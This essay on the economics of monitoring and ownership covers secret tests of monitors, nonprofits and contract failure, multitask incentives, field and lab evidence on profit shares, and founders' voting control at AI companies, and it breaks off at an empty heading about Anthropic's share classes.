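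Ownership therefore still matters here, because the bidder removes the managers for the sake of the claim to the profit that comes with the shares. In Fama and Jensen's account, the monitor doesn't have to hold that claim all the time, as long as somebody can buy it, along with the votes, when the managers run the firm badly.

This last defence disappears if nobody can buy enough votes. The founder in the earlier example keeps a majority of the votes with 10% of the shares. Even if the share price fell by half and a bidder bought every other share, the bidder could not replace the board. Directors might still worry about their reputations, but a director who opposed the founder could lose the seat. A founder who never expects to look for another job also has little to fear from the market for managers.

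Fama and Jensen accepted that a single executive sometimes dominates a company, but thought that such a company would suffer in competition. This can take a long time, though, and may never happen if the company has few rivals or an unusually good product. They also pointed to news reports of boards removing chief executives who had seemed all-powerful. Those examples are less reassuring when the chief executive can elect the board.

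A firm can discipline its managers without a hostile takeover if people with a reason to replace them have the votes to do it. Law and accounting partnerships don't allow outsiders to buy partners' shares, which rules out a hostile takeover. But the partners elect the managing committee, understand its work and can vote it out.

### Paying the monitor to pass secret tests

Rahman's answer, which does not depend on votes, is to test the monitor secretly. A restaurant owner can run such a test by secretly taking money from the till, and the same method can work for someone who monitors people. In Rahman's model, Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and a third person, the principal, sets their pay. The principal usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, and secretly, tells him to rest. Robinson is paid only if his report matches the secret instruction.

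Suppose checking on Friday costs Robinson 10, and the principal tells Friday to rest on one day in five, chosen at random. Robinson receives 15 for correctly reporting that Friday worked, 60 for correctly reporting that he rested, and nothing for a wrong report. His average results per day are:

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 24 | 10 | 14 |
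| Always reports that Friday worked | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Always reports that Friday rested | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If Robinson checks, he earns an average of 12 from the working days and 12 from the resting days. If he doesn't, he can collect only one of the two amounts. So it pays him to check, even though he owns none of the profit. Friday has a reason to work when told to, because on those days the principal pays him only if Robinson confirms that he worked.

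The principal loses Friday's output on the one day in five used for tests. The principal could test less often, but would then have to offer a larger reward for catching a lapse. If Friday rested on only one day in a hundred, Robinson would need 1,200 for spotting it to keep his average reward at 12. Rahman suggested that a harmless secret instruction, such as changing the colour of Friday's socks, might avoid the loss.

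According to Rahman, making Robinson the owner would do worse. Robinson would then pay Friday's wage himself after the work was finished, so he could save money by claiming that Friday had rested, without checking what Friday had done. The residual claim would give Robinson a reason to cheat, as with the pension fund. This argument assumes that the two won't deal with each other again. An owner who regularly cheated workers might struggle to find new ones, but Rahman noted that some temptation to understate their effort would remain even in a long relationship.

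Secret tests can uncover some kinds of abuse as well as slackness. Police departments in Oakland and New York staged opportunities for corruption, for example by leaving wallets full of marked money near officers to see who would hand them in. But an officer who returns a wallet might still accept a bribe large enough to retire on. Testers can only stage situations that are fairly cheap and safe to create, and a test works only if the person being tested can't easily tell it from a real situation.

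Rahman also had an answer to the worry that monitors will always find new ways to cheat. Suppose Robinson finds an easier way of checking that gives the same reports as the original method would, whatever Friday does. The principal can't detect this shortcut, but doesn't need to, because Robinson will still catch Friday whenever he rests. If a shortcut changes the reports, the principal can design a test that makes it unprofitable. So the principal doesn't need a second monitor to watch how Robinson does his job. This argument applies only to Robinson's reporting on Friday. It wouldn't stop Robinson from using his access to the workplace to steal the tools.

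The main weakness, as Rahman admitted, is collusion. If Friday tells Robinson the day's instruction, Robinson can collect his pay without checking, and Friday can rest on a day he was told to work. The principal can change the contract so that Friday has no reason to reveal the instruction for free, but with only one worker, no contract can stop Robinson from paying him for it.

The principal also has to keep the bargain. Ann could take money from the till, wait for Bob to report a mismatch, and then avoid paying him by denying that she took it. Rahman's basic model rules this out by assuming that the principal commits to the contract in advance and can prove what the instructions were. Ann might, for example, leave a sealed note with a lawyer each evening, though Bob would then have to trust the lawyer.

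### Who is left at the top

All these arrangements need a court or something like it. The budget breaker needs one to enforce the claim to the team's output, the bidder needs one to make the old directors leave, and Robinson needs one if the principal refuses to pay. Alchian and Demsetz's owner also needs one to enforce contracts with the team.

The accounts differ more in what the person at the top wants. Holmstrom's outsider has a claim to profit but collects it when the team fails, so the team needs someone who will take the money but cannot influence the result. The takeover bidder profits from fixing a badly run company. That motive is much safer to rely on, but only if the bidder can buy the votes.

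Rahman also designed a version in which the principal has no financial stake. It adds a second worker, Saturday, and makes Robinson pay the two workers according to his reports, with penalties if he gets the principal's instructions wrong. All the money passes between Robinson, Friday and Saturday, so the principal neither gains nor loses, and Rahman concluded that nobody needs to monitor the principal. Such a principal has no reason to lie, but would also lose nothing by selling the day's instructions to Robinson, who would pay to know them in advance. The principal would have to be someone who refuses the bribe anyway, like one of Hurwicz's intervenors.

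## The case for giving no one a claim to the profit

Rahman designed a principal with no financial stake, and so no reason to lie about the results. Some lawyers and economists make a similar argument about whole organisations. If customers, donors or bystanders can't judge what they are getting, the person in charge can often make money by giving them less, and an owner would keep all of that money. The people who can't judge may be safer if nobody has a claim to the profit.

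### Buyers who can't check

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this idea to explain why nonprofits exist. Most buyers can see roughly what they have bought, and can complain or go elsewhere if it is bad. Hansmann called it "contract failure" when they can't. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates the theory with foreign famine relief and nursing care, where the person paying can't easily observe the work.

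Suppose you give a company $100 to feed people abroad. If the owner delivers $60 worth of food and keeps $40, you will probably never find out. An honest rival can't easily win your business, because you can't tell which company is honest.

A nonprofit's manager could also deliver only $60 worth of food, but the nondistribution constraint would prevent the manager from taking the other $40 as profit. Some of it might go on a bigger office or a slightly higher salary, but the manager would still gain less from cheating than the owner would. You therefore have less to fear from a nonprofit, and you can tell this from its legal form alone.

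*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes this reasoning. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what the two managers would gain from cheating. The managers may also have different amounts to lose. A scandal might destroy a business that its owner could have sold for millions, while a salaried manager might lose only a job.

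*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts a version of contract failure for donors but not for customers, and argues that nonprofits serving customers solve a different problem. Donors seem the clearer case, because someone who pays for famine relief may never meet anyone who received it, whereas parents who use a nursery see their child every evening.

### What donors fear from an owner

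Fama and Jensen gave another reason for donors to avoid owners, which applies even if donors can judge quality perfectly. Suppose a theatre costs $100,000 a year to run and sells $70,000 worth of tickets. A donor gives it $50,000, hoping for better productions. If the theatre has an owner, the owner can put on the same plays as before and keep the remaining $20,000. Fama and Jensen doubted that any contract specifying the owner's share would reassure donors. A nonprofit has no residual claimant, and they thought this explained why nonprofits dominate activities that rely on donations.

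Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. A profit-seeking owner values the next dollar about as much after a donation as before it, so the donation doesn't change how much the owner skimps on quality. A nonprofit's manager can take a surplus only as comforts at work, such as a pleasant office and long holidays, and gains little from more of them after already having plenty. A donation therefore weakens the manager's incentive to save money by lowering quality.

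The model also implies that donors give less to a nonprofit that has plenty of other income. Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that City Year, an American youth service organisation, had great difficulty finding private donors at first, apparently because it already received a lot of public money.

An organisation without an owner still has managers who might misuse the donations, and nobody can buy it to replace them. Fama and Jensen argued that nonprofits therefore need a different kind of board from companies. Few if any of the voting members are employees. Most are substantial donors who serve without pay, and their continued giving shows other donors that they take the job seriously. University trustees often know little about research, so they rely on faculty committees and outside reviewers. Presidents and deans usually serve fixed terms, with a formal evaluation at the end of each.

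Fama and Jensen knew of only one donor-financed organisation without such a board, the Roman Catholic Church. They suggested that the clergy's vows partly took its place. A priest without a family has less reason to divert money, and his future is tied to the Church because his years of training are of little use elsewhere. They also interpreted the lay councils of Protestant churches as a response to Catholic clergy who had misused donations.

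### A head with two jobs

Contract failure concerns what an owner might do to people who can't check. A related problem arises inside any organisation whose head has several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. Some teachers might also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

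Suppose the head of an AI company has to make a profit and also prevent harm to outsiders. Accountants can measure the profit, but nobody can measure safety very well. The head is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are divided. The value of the work to everyone affected is the hours spent on profit multiplied by the hours spent on safety, so neither is worth anything without the other. On a flat salary, the head will follow the board's request to spend 20 hours on each, and the value is 400. If the board adds even a small bonus for profit, an hour on profit pays better than an hour on safety. The head then spends all 40 hours on profit, and perhaps some overtime too, and the value of the work falls to zero.

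Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily measure punctuality, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the latter two matter enough, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even though one would be easy to include.

This example is extreme because any bonus eliminates safety work altogether. More realistically, the head might do some safety work out of conscience, and each extra hour on profit might take only *k* hours away from it. Suppose an hour on profit adds *p* to profit, and an hour on safety prevents harm worth *v* to outsiders. An hour that the bonus attracts to profit is then worth only *p* − *kv*. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if profit is measurable without error, the bonus for that hour should equal this amount, so the head's share of the profit should be

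1 − *kv*/*p*.

For example, if an hour on profit adds 100 and takes half an hour away from safety, the best shares are:

| Harm that an hour of safety work prevents | Best share of the profit for the head |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 0% |
| 300 | −50% |

Alchian and Demsetz's owner, who keeps the whole profit, is the right monitor only in the top row. The bottom row would require the head to pay a penalty when profit rises. The head could avoid the penalty by losing money on purpose, so in practice the lowest sensible share is zero.

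Ownership can solve the problem if the neglected task adds to the value of something the owner can sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the kitchen because the company would bear the loss, whereas a franchisee who did so would own a less valuable restaurant. So it can make sense to give someone strong incentives for both tasks or weak incentives for both.

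This supports Alchian and Demsetz's view that an owner should be able to sell the business. But the ability to sell doesn't help with harm to outsiders. A buyer will pay less for a restaurant with a broken oven, but not for a company whose product injures strangers, unless the injuries cost the company money through lawsuits or lost customers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A company could pay its head of sales a commission and its head of safety a flat salary. But when the two disagree about a release, somebody has to decide, and that person is responsible for both sales and safety.

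### Why a selfish founder might give up the profit

If customers distrust owners, a founder may do better by not owning the firm. Glaeser and Shleifer showed that this can be true even if the founder cares only about personal gain.

A hypothetical founder is opening a nursery where good care costs $900 per child and poor care costs $800. Parents pay in advance and can't prove in court that the care was poor, but the damage to the founder's reputation or conscience from providing it would be equivalent to losing $80. In a nonprofit, the founder can enjoy the surplus only through perks such as long holidays and free meals, and each dollar spent on them is worth 60 cents to the founder.

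After parents have paid, an owner saves $100 by providing poor care and loses $80, so the owner does it. The founder of a nonprofit would get only $60 worth of comforts for the same $80 loss, and so provides good care. Parents foresee this, and pay the nonprofit more:

| | Owner | Founder of a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Price parents pay | $950 | $1,100 |
| Cost of care | $800 | $900 |
| Surplus | $150 | $200 |
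| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $150 | $120 |
| Loss of reputation or conscience | $80 | $0 |
| Founder's gain | $70 | $120 |

Let *q* be quality, *c*(*q*) its cost, *b* what the founder loses for each unit of quality withheld, and *d* the value to the founder of a dollar's worth of comforts. An owner chooses the quality at which *c*′(*q*) = *b*, and the founder of a nonprofit chooses the quality at which *d*·*c*′(*q*) = *b*. If *d* is less than 1 and each improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit's quality is higher.

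Founders have no incentive to choose the nonprofit form if the business is profitable enough. If parents would pay $500 more for either kind of care, the owner of a for-profit would gain $570, while the nonprofit's $700 surplus would be worth only $420 to its founder. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. A founder might also start as a nonprofit to win people's trust and then try to convert once the profits grew, so the strength of the commitment depends on how well the law stops the founder from collecting those profits.

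Customers have other protections, including competition and sellers' reputations. Diamond buyers can ask the Gemological Institute of America to certify a stone's quality, so diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits. But this monitor is itself a nonprofit with no owner, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggested that this was partly to assure buyers that it had little reason to let sellers corrupt it. The nondistribution constraint wouldn't stop an employee from pocketing a bribe, though.

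### Cuts that no contract can forbid

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to run a service themselves or hire a company. A public manager, like the head of a nonprofit, has no claim to the profit. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when this is an advantage, using prisons as their main example.

In their model, a manager can look for ways to save money that lower quality without breaking the contract. A private contractor can put these into practice without asking and keep the whole saving. A public manager needs the government's approval, and the two split whatever gain remains after subtracting the harm. Suppose each idea below saves $100 and costs the manager $40 in effort to develop:

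| Idea | Harm | Overall gain after effort | Contractor's gain | Public manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire untrained guards | $80 | −$20 | $60 | −$30 |
| Serve plainer meals | $30 | $30 | $60 | −$5 |

The contractor pursues both ideas, and is wrong to pursue the one about the guards, because the contractor ignores the harm. The public manager pursues neither, and wrongly passes up the idea about the meals because half of the net gain isn't worth the effort. The public manager's incentives are weaker still if the government can replace the manager and still use the idea. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues that this assumption about replacement isn't needed to explain public managers' weak incentives, because they lack control rights and face softer limits on their budgets.

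A contractor also has at least as much reason as a public manager to think of improvements, because the government must negotiate to get them. Hart and colleagues therefore predicted that private provision would always be cheaper but could be better or worse. They favoured private rubbish collection, where cutting costs does little damage. They also thought competition could make private schools work well if parents could judge them, though patients find it harder to judge hospitals.

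Prison contracts can be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, including rules on the number of meals and their calories. But its standards on the use of force and the quality of guards were vague. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they spent less on guards.

The evidence on quality was limited. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. At a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor hired people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The contractor had also broken some explicit terms of its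 contract, which the government had failed to enforce.

Hart and colleagues used a more extreme example to explain why governments don't privatise their armed forces. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could demand an enormous payment in an emergency, or threaten the country itself. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. The country is protected by the government's power to remove the general in time, rather than by the general's fixed salary, so a general whom nobody could dismiss would be dangerous even without a claim to any profit.

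### What happens to the surplus

The strongest objection, which underlies Alchian and Demsetz's prediction that nonprofits will be slack, is that managers who can't take the surplus as profit can still spend it on comfort, prestige or projects they like. In the nursery example, the nonprofit spends $200 on comforts worth $120 to the founder, so $80 is wasted. The founder may also neglect the work, and so may a head on a flat salary who is supposed to run safety tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom avoided this difficulty by assuming that people are happy to work up to a certain number of hours and will do what their employer asks during them.

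Glaeser and Shleifer accept that there is waste, but regard it as a necessary consequence of protecting parents. The nonprofit founder doesn't cheat them precisely because comforts are a poor substitute for cash. A board of unpaid donors can limit the waste, and a religious order that restricts its members' consumption may limit it further. The nonprofit form also tends to attract people who care about the work, and so have a reason to work hard without owning the profit. Henri Dunant, for example, who founded the Red Cross, neglected his business and spent most of his life in poverty.

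This reply works better for comfort than for prestige or power. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that *d* is less than 1 because a founder with cash could buy most comforts elsewhere. But a founder can't simply buy command of a famous institution. If the head values what the organisation's money can do as much as personal income, *d* is 1, and the nonprofit cuts quality as much as an owner would. If the head values it more, *d* is above 1 and the nonprofit cuts quality further. So the nondistribution constraint protects well against a greedy head, but little or not at all against an ambitious one who wants the organisation to grow at other people's expense.

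The two sides mostly agree on the direction of the incentives' effects but disagree on their size. The empirical question is whether, when nobody can claim the profit, hidden harm falls by enough to outweigh the increase in waste and neglect. Waste often shows up in the accounts, but hidden harm is much harder to find. Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that quality a court can't verify may also be difficult for a researcher to measure, which might explain why some comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals found no difference. A good test needs a form of skimping that customers are likely to miss but a researcher can count, such as the use of sedatives to keep nursing-home patients quiet.

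## Evidence on what people do when they keep the profit

The arguments for and against ownership both predict that people act differently when they keep more of the profit. Alchian and Demsetz expected owners to watch the work more closely, and Hansmann expected them to skimp where customers couldn't check. The same owner might do both. Researchers have studied these responses on farms and in restaurants, laboratories, plywood mills and nursing homes, and have learned more about effort than about harm.

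### A larger share of the crop

Able and ambitious people may be more likely to become owners, so comparing owners with employees is a poor way to find out what ownership does. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues avoided this problem in *Moral Hazard* (2019) by running an experiment in Uganda. The development organisation BRAC leased small plots to 304 women in 237 villages, trained them and gave them seeds. All the women agreed to hand over half of their crop. BRAC then told the tenants in some randomly chosen villages that they could keep three-quarters.

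The formula for the monitor's share implies that a tenant's share of the crop should affect how much the tenant spends on growing it. If a tenant buys a dollar of fertiliser, it must add two dollars to the harvest for the tenant to break even on a half share, but only $1.33 on a three-quarters share.

Tenants who kept half of their crop grew an average of $95 worth a plot, adjusted for local prices. Those who kept three-quarters grew $56 more, an increase of about 60%. They spent more than twice as much on fertiliser and owned tools worth about 30% more. They also expected to be richer, which alone might have changed their behaviour, so a third group kept half the crop but received an extra payment. That group grew only $5 more than the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the increase came from the larger share rather than the extra income.

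Tenants who owe half their crop have more reason to hide some of it, so the researchers sent agriculture students to estimate each crop before the harvest. The differences were much smaller in the tenants' own reports than in the students' estimates.

The tenants with the larger share also took more risk by planting more maize, tomatoes and peanuts, which depend more on rainfall than beans do. Burchardi and colleagues calculated that the extra inputs and the riskier planting could each account for about half of the increase in output, though they couldn't measure the return on risk directly. Soil tests found no sign that tenants had exhausted the soil, as they might have done since someone else would bear the loss after the lease ended. But the experiment lasted only two seasons.

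BRAC received less from each plot, about $38 instead of $48, because its share fell by half and the crop less than doubled. A landlord who wanted to make money wouldn't have offered these terms without charging for them.

The researchers could not measure the crops of a quarter of the tenants in the first season and more than a third in the second, but the main result held even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing women. A more important limitation here is that the tenants did their own farming. The experiment is very good evidence that people work harder when they keep more of what they produce, but it does not show whether they supervise others better.

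### Supervision in fast-food restaurants

Fast-food chains offer a closer test of supervision. A franchisee who saves a dollar by catching an idle worker keeps all of it, because the chain's royalty depends on sales, while the salaried manager of a company-owned restaurant keeps little or none. Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, started from the idea that salaried managers have less reason to supervise closely, so the chain might have to pay workers more to deter idleness. If a manager catches idle workers half as often, losing the job must hurt them twice as much to deter them equally, and the chain can achieve this by paying more than they could earn elsewhere.

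Krueger found in two sets of data that company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers about 9% more than franchised ones, and full-time crew about 2% more. Pay also rose faster with length of service at company-owned restaurants, which gives people another reason to keep their jobs. The larger gap for managers fits the theory, since their work is presumably harder to check than a cook's.

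This evidence is indirect, because Krueger compared what people earned, not how closely anyone watched them. Franchisees may pay less because they supervise better, in which case the restaurant wastes less. But they also keep every dollar they cut from wages, so they may simply bargain harder, which may only move money from the staff to themselves. We can't distinguish these explanations from the pay gap alone.

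### Voting on a monitor

In *Monitoring in Teams* (2011), Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach tested Alchian and Demsetz's argument more directly by letting teams decide whether to hire a monitor. According to their 2008 draft, students at the University of Erfurt played 30 rounds in groups of six, each with five team members and an "observer" who could serve as the monitor.

In each round, every member received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project, which tripled them. Without monitoring, the five members shared the result equally. If member *i* contributed *c*ᵢ and the whole team contributed *C*, the member ended up with

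10 − *c*ᵢ + 3*C*/5.

Each token contributed therefore returned 0.6 to the person who gave it, and a selfish member would contribute nothing. But the group could buy monitoring. If it bought enough, the computer divided half of the output in proportion to what each member had contributed, and if it bought five units, the computer divided all of it that way. A token then returned 1.8 in the first case and 3 in the second, so a member earned the most by contributing everything.

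Either the members bought the monitoring themselves, or the observer bought it and received a quarter of the output. Each group played five rounds with no monitoring, five with the members in charge of it and five with the observer in charge. The group then voted three times on whether the members or the observer should be in charge.

With no monitoring, members contributed about half their tokens at first and less as time went on, much as Alchian and Demsetz would expect. They would also have expected the members to be poor monitors, since each would prefer the others to pay. The observer had no such excuse, and stood to earn 37.5 tokens if everyone contributed fully. But in the versions where monitoring cost everyone the same, the members bought enough of it 95% of the time during the trial rounds, and the observers only 82.5% of the time. The votes depended on how difficult it was for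 the members to do the job themselves:

| Monitoring by the members | Groups | Votes won by the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 token each, and two must pay | 12 | 1 of 36 |
| Costs 1 token each, and four must pay | 12 | 0 of 36 |
| Costs 3 tokens each, and four must pay | 6 | 11 of 18 |
| A selfish member never gains by paying | 8 | 10 of 24 |

The last version is closest to the problem Alchian and Demsetz had in mind. During the trial rounds, members contributed an average of 3.7 tokens without monitoring, 5.2 when they monitored themselves and 6.5 under the observer. Only one of the eight groups chose the observer in the first vote. Members then began to leave the monitoring to one another, and four groups chose the observer in the second vote and five in the third. Grosse and colleagues interpreted this as Alchian and Demsetz's firm emerging in the laboratory, but warned that small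 changes to the numbers would have removed the conditions that produced it.

In the versions where monitoring was cheap, the members had a good reason to reject the observer. If everyone contributed fully, each member earned 29 or 30 tokens when the team monitored itself, but only 22.5 with the observer. However, the experimenters had set the observer's share at a quarter of output. An observer who accepted 5% of the maximum output of 150 tokens would have received 7.5, more than the 4 tokens that four units of monitoring cost. Each member would have kept 28.5, nearly as much as when the team monitored itself. In a real market, rivals for the job could make such an offer. The votes therefore show that teams reject an expensive monitor they can do without, but they don't show whether teams would reject a cheap one.

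The experiment also doesn't show whether a larger share makes a better monitor, because it didn't compare observers with different shares of the same output. And observers couldn't cheat, because the computer measured each person's contribution and paid out the money.

Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022), in *Limiting the Leader*, gave the monitor more opportunity to misbehave. They put 176 students at Florida State University into teams of four. In most teams, one member acted as leader, decided whether to monitor, and announced how many tokens to take before the others received anything. Monitoring was free in 16 teams and cost the leader 20 tokens in another 16.

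Leaders monitored in 79% of rounds when monitoring was free but only 35% when it was costly. Monitoring roughly doubled what the team contributed, but when leaders claimed too much for themselves, the other members contributed less. In the teams where monitoring was costly, leaders earned an average of about 24 tokens in rounds when they monitored and 31 when they didn't, which helps explain why many gave up on it.

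Another 12 teams had no leader, and the computer switched monitoring on as soon as output covered its cost. These teams contributed 63 of a possible 80 tokens, compared with 47 under leaders who could monitor for free and 32 under leaders who had to pay. The teams without a leader also could not skip the monitoring, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaders do harm.

These leaders took their money first and left the others to share what remained, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's owner promises the others fixed wages and gets paid last. An owner who demands too much of the output has to offer lower wages, which people can see before they accept the job. The results are therefore a better argument against letting monitors take what they like before others are paid than against giving them the residual.

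### Mills without a central owner

Alchian and Demsetz thought that sharing the profit among everyone would work only in small teams, or where the work was hard to judge from outside. The plywood industry of the American Pacific Northwest does not fit this view easily, since workers owned seven of the thirteen plywood mills in Washington State in 1990.

*Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) compared seven of these cooperatives with 27 conventional mills in the state, using 170 observations from 1968 to 1986. The mills used much the same machinery and methods. Each cooperative member had one vote, regardless of how many shares they owned. The members elected a board from among themselves, and the board hired a general manager, who often owned no shares. In a mill with 200 members holding one share each, a member who saved the mill a dollar by catching a colleague slacking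 would gain half a cent.

Making plywood is also fairly easy to supervise, so a mill with a boss who kept the profit should have had an advantage. But an earlier survey had found that conventional mills used six or seven supervisors on each shift, while cooperatives used only one or two. When one cooperative became a conventional mill, it quadrupled its number of supervisors. Craig and Pencavel answered Alchian and Demsetz's question about who monitors the monitor by saying that "the workers monitor each other".

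This didn't seem to lower the cooperatives' output. Craig and Pencavel estimated that they produced 13% to 15% more than non-union conventional mills from the same labour, logs and machinery, although this difference could have been due to chance. The economists Berman and Berman had earlier estimated that cooperatives produced about 19% less than conventional mills. But their calculation left out the logs, and the cooperatives got more plywood from each log, so it may have understated their productivity.

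If workers can monitor one another this well, it is puzzling that they own so few firms. Craig and Pencavel attributed this more to financial problems than to slack work. In the 1980s, a share in one of the more profitable mills could cost over $80,000, so members' savings and wages often depended on the same company. Banks were reluctant to make long-term loans to a firm whose manager couldn't commit it to anything without asking the members. Craig and Pencavel found in an earlier paper, *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992), that the shares sold for much less than membership was worth. This weakens one of Alchian and Demsetz's reasons for ownership, because members who can't sell at full value have less reason to make investments that pay off after they leave.

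The cooperatives were by far the most dangerous mills in the industry, according to the same survey that counted the supervisors. Part of the difference may have come from reporting, since injured workers could claim compensation and the cooperatives had fewer supervisors to dispute their claims. But another researcher, Grunberg, concluded that the gap was partly real and that the cooperatives gave safety a very low priority.

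Profit doesn't obviously explain this, because most of the people at risk were the owners. A member who took a dangerous shortcut would share any gain with the whole mill but suffer the injury alone. Colleagues may quickly notice someone who is slow but leave it to somebody else to enforce the safety rules. If so, mutual monitoring can work well for output and still miss other things.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned mills to their owners at random. People who put their savings into a cooperative may be unusually committed to it, and seven mills is a small number. Craig and Pencavel found no sign that workers had taken over mills especially suited to cooperation, and several cooperatives had started with old plants that private owners no longer wanted. Even so, the study shows that some groups of workers can do without a central owner, though it doesn't establish whether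 most could.

### Nursing homes after a buyout

Patients in American nursing homes are often too ill to shop around, and they tend to go to the nearest home. The government pays most of the bill. Hansmann would expect an owner to skimp under these conditions, and researchers can count deaths as one measure of harm.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when private-equity firms bought nursing homes. These firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to make a large return within a few years. The homes were already run for profit, so the purchases strengthened an existing motive.

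The data in the 2023 version of the paper cover 4.2 million patients who had short stays between 2000 and 2017, all on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, in 128 deals.

The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple before-and-after comparison misleadingly shows deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days rising by only about 2%. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far each patient lived from a private-equity home. Living close to one makes you more likely to go there, but it shouldn't have much to do with how ill you are. They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death by 11%, meaning 11 more deaths for every 100 that would have happened anyway. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit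 Patients* (2021), had put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

Changes in staffing may explain part of the increase in deaths. After the purchases, nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%. These assistants help patients move about, keep them company, and clean to prevent infections. The homes employed more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. The extra deaths were mostly among patients at lower risk, who may have depended more on the assistants. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, in which people with a strong incentive neglect the work that is hardest to measure.

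The homes' official quality ratings also fell, so the decline was partly visible, but other research has found that patients and their families take little notice of these ratings. Bills to Medicare rose by about 8% on the distance-based estimate. The homes' reported profits didn't rise, but they spent more on fees to the private-equity firms, rent on buildings they had sold, and interest, which more than tripled. An owner can therefore take money out of a business without showing it as profit, which matters for any rule that tries to limit what owners receive.

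Gupta and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the stronger profit motive from the effects of other things private-equity firms bring, such as debt and a plan to sell. The firms also chose which nursing homes to buy. The homes they chose showed no sign of getting worse beforehand, but the results might not apply to homes they passed over.

Some other studies have been more favourable. Huang and Bowblis found little decline in quality at five chains in Ohio, though they didn't look at deaths. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that private-equity homes did as well as other homes or better. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity ownership increased nurse staffing where homes faced a lot of competition and reduced it where they didn't. That fits Alchian and Demsetz's argument quite well, since they relied on people's ability to go elsewhere to keep an owner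 fair.

### Effort inside the firm and harm outside it

All the studies except the nursing-home one are mainly about effort and pay among people who work together. Even the accidents in the plywood mills mostly hurt their owners. In the nursing homes, the people harmed had no share in the profit and no contract that could guarantee good care. But they were customers, and some could have chosen another home.

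The studies provide good evidence that people work harder when they keep more of the profit, and some evidence that they cut care when patients can't easily judge it, but none measured harm to people who had no dealings with the firm. For example, the tenants in Uganda who used more fertiliser may have polluted their neighbours' water, but the experiment was not designed to detect it.

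## Founders with large stakes or controlling votes

In Alchian and Demsetz's classical firm, the person who gives the orders also keeps the profit. Founders who run AI companies give the orders too, but they keep only part of the profit, sometimes a very small part. They lose money on their shares when the company does badly, which may discipline them, but their votes may also entrench them, because nobody can remove a founder who controls the board. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how far a founder's share of the votes exceeds their share of the profit.

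### Four companies compared

The vote-profit gap is a controller's percentage of the votes minus the controller's percentage of the profit. In a one-owner firm it is zero. At four companies that build advanced AI it is large:

| Company | Controller | Share of profit | Share of votes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 48% | about 82% | 34 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 14% | about 61% | 47 |
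| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 6% | about 52% | 46 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | about 10% | at least 50.1% | at least 40 |

The SpaceX figures come from press reports and are less certain than the others. The Meta and Alphabet figures are rounded from the companies' 2025 proxy statements, the documents that American companies send to shareholders before their annual meetings.

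SpaceX makes rockets and merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk is the closest of the controllers in the table to Alchian and Demsetz's owner, since he would bear almost half of any loss in the company's value. He can also outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Zuckerberg's position follows from the arithmetic of ten-vote shares. A founder who holds a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes against the public's one, has this fraction of the votes:

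*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

With *k* equal to 10, a stake of a little under 14% gives about 61% of the votes, and a majority requires a stake of more than 9.1%. Page and Brin control Alphabet, Google's parent company, with about 6% because Alphabet has issued a great many non-voting shares as well as ten-vote shares.

Anthropic's figures need more explanation, because its founders' main source of votes has no connection with how many shares they own.

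### Anthropic's five classes of share

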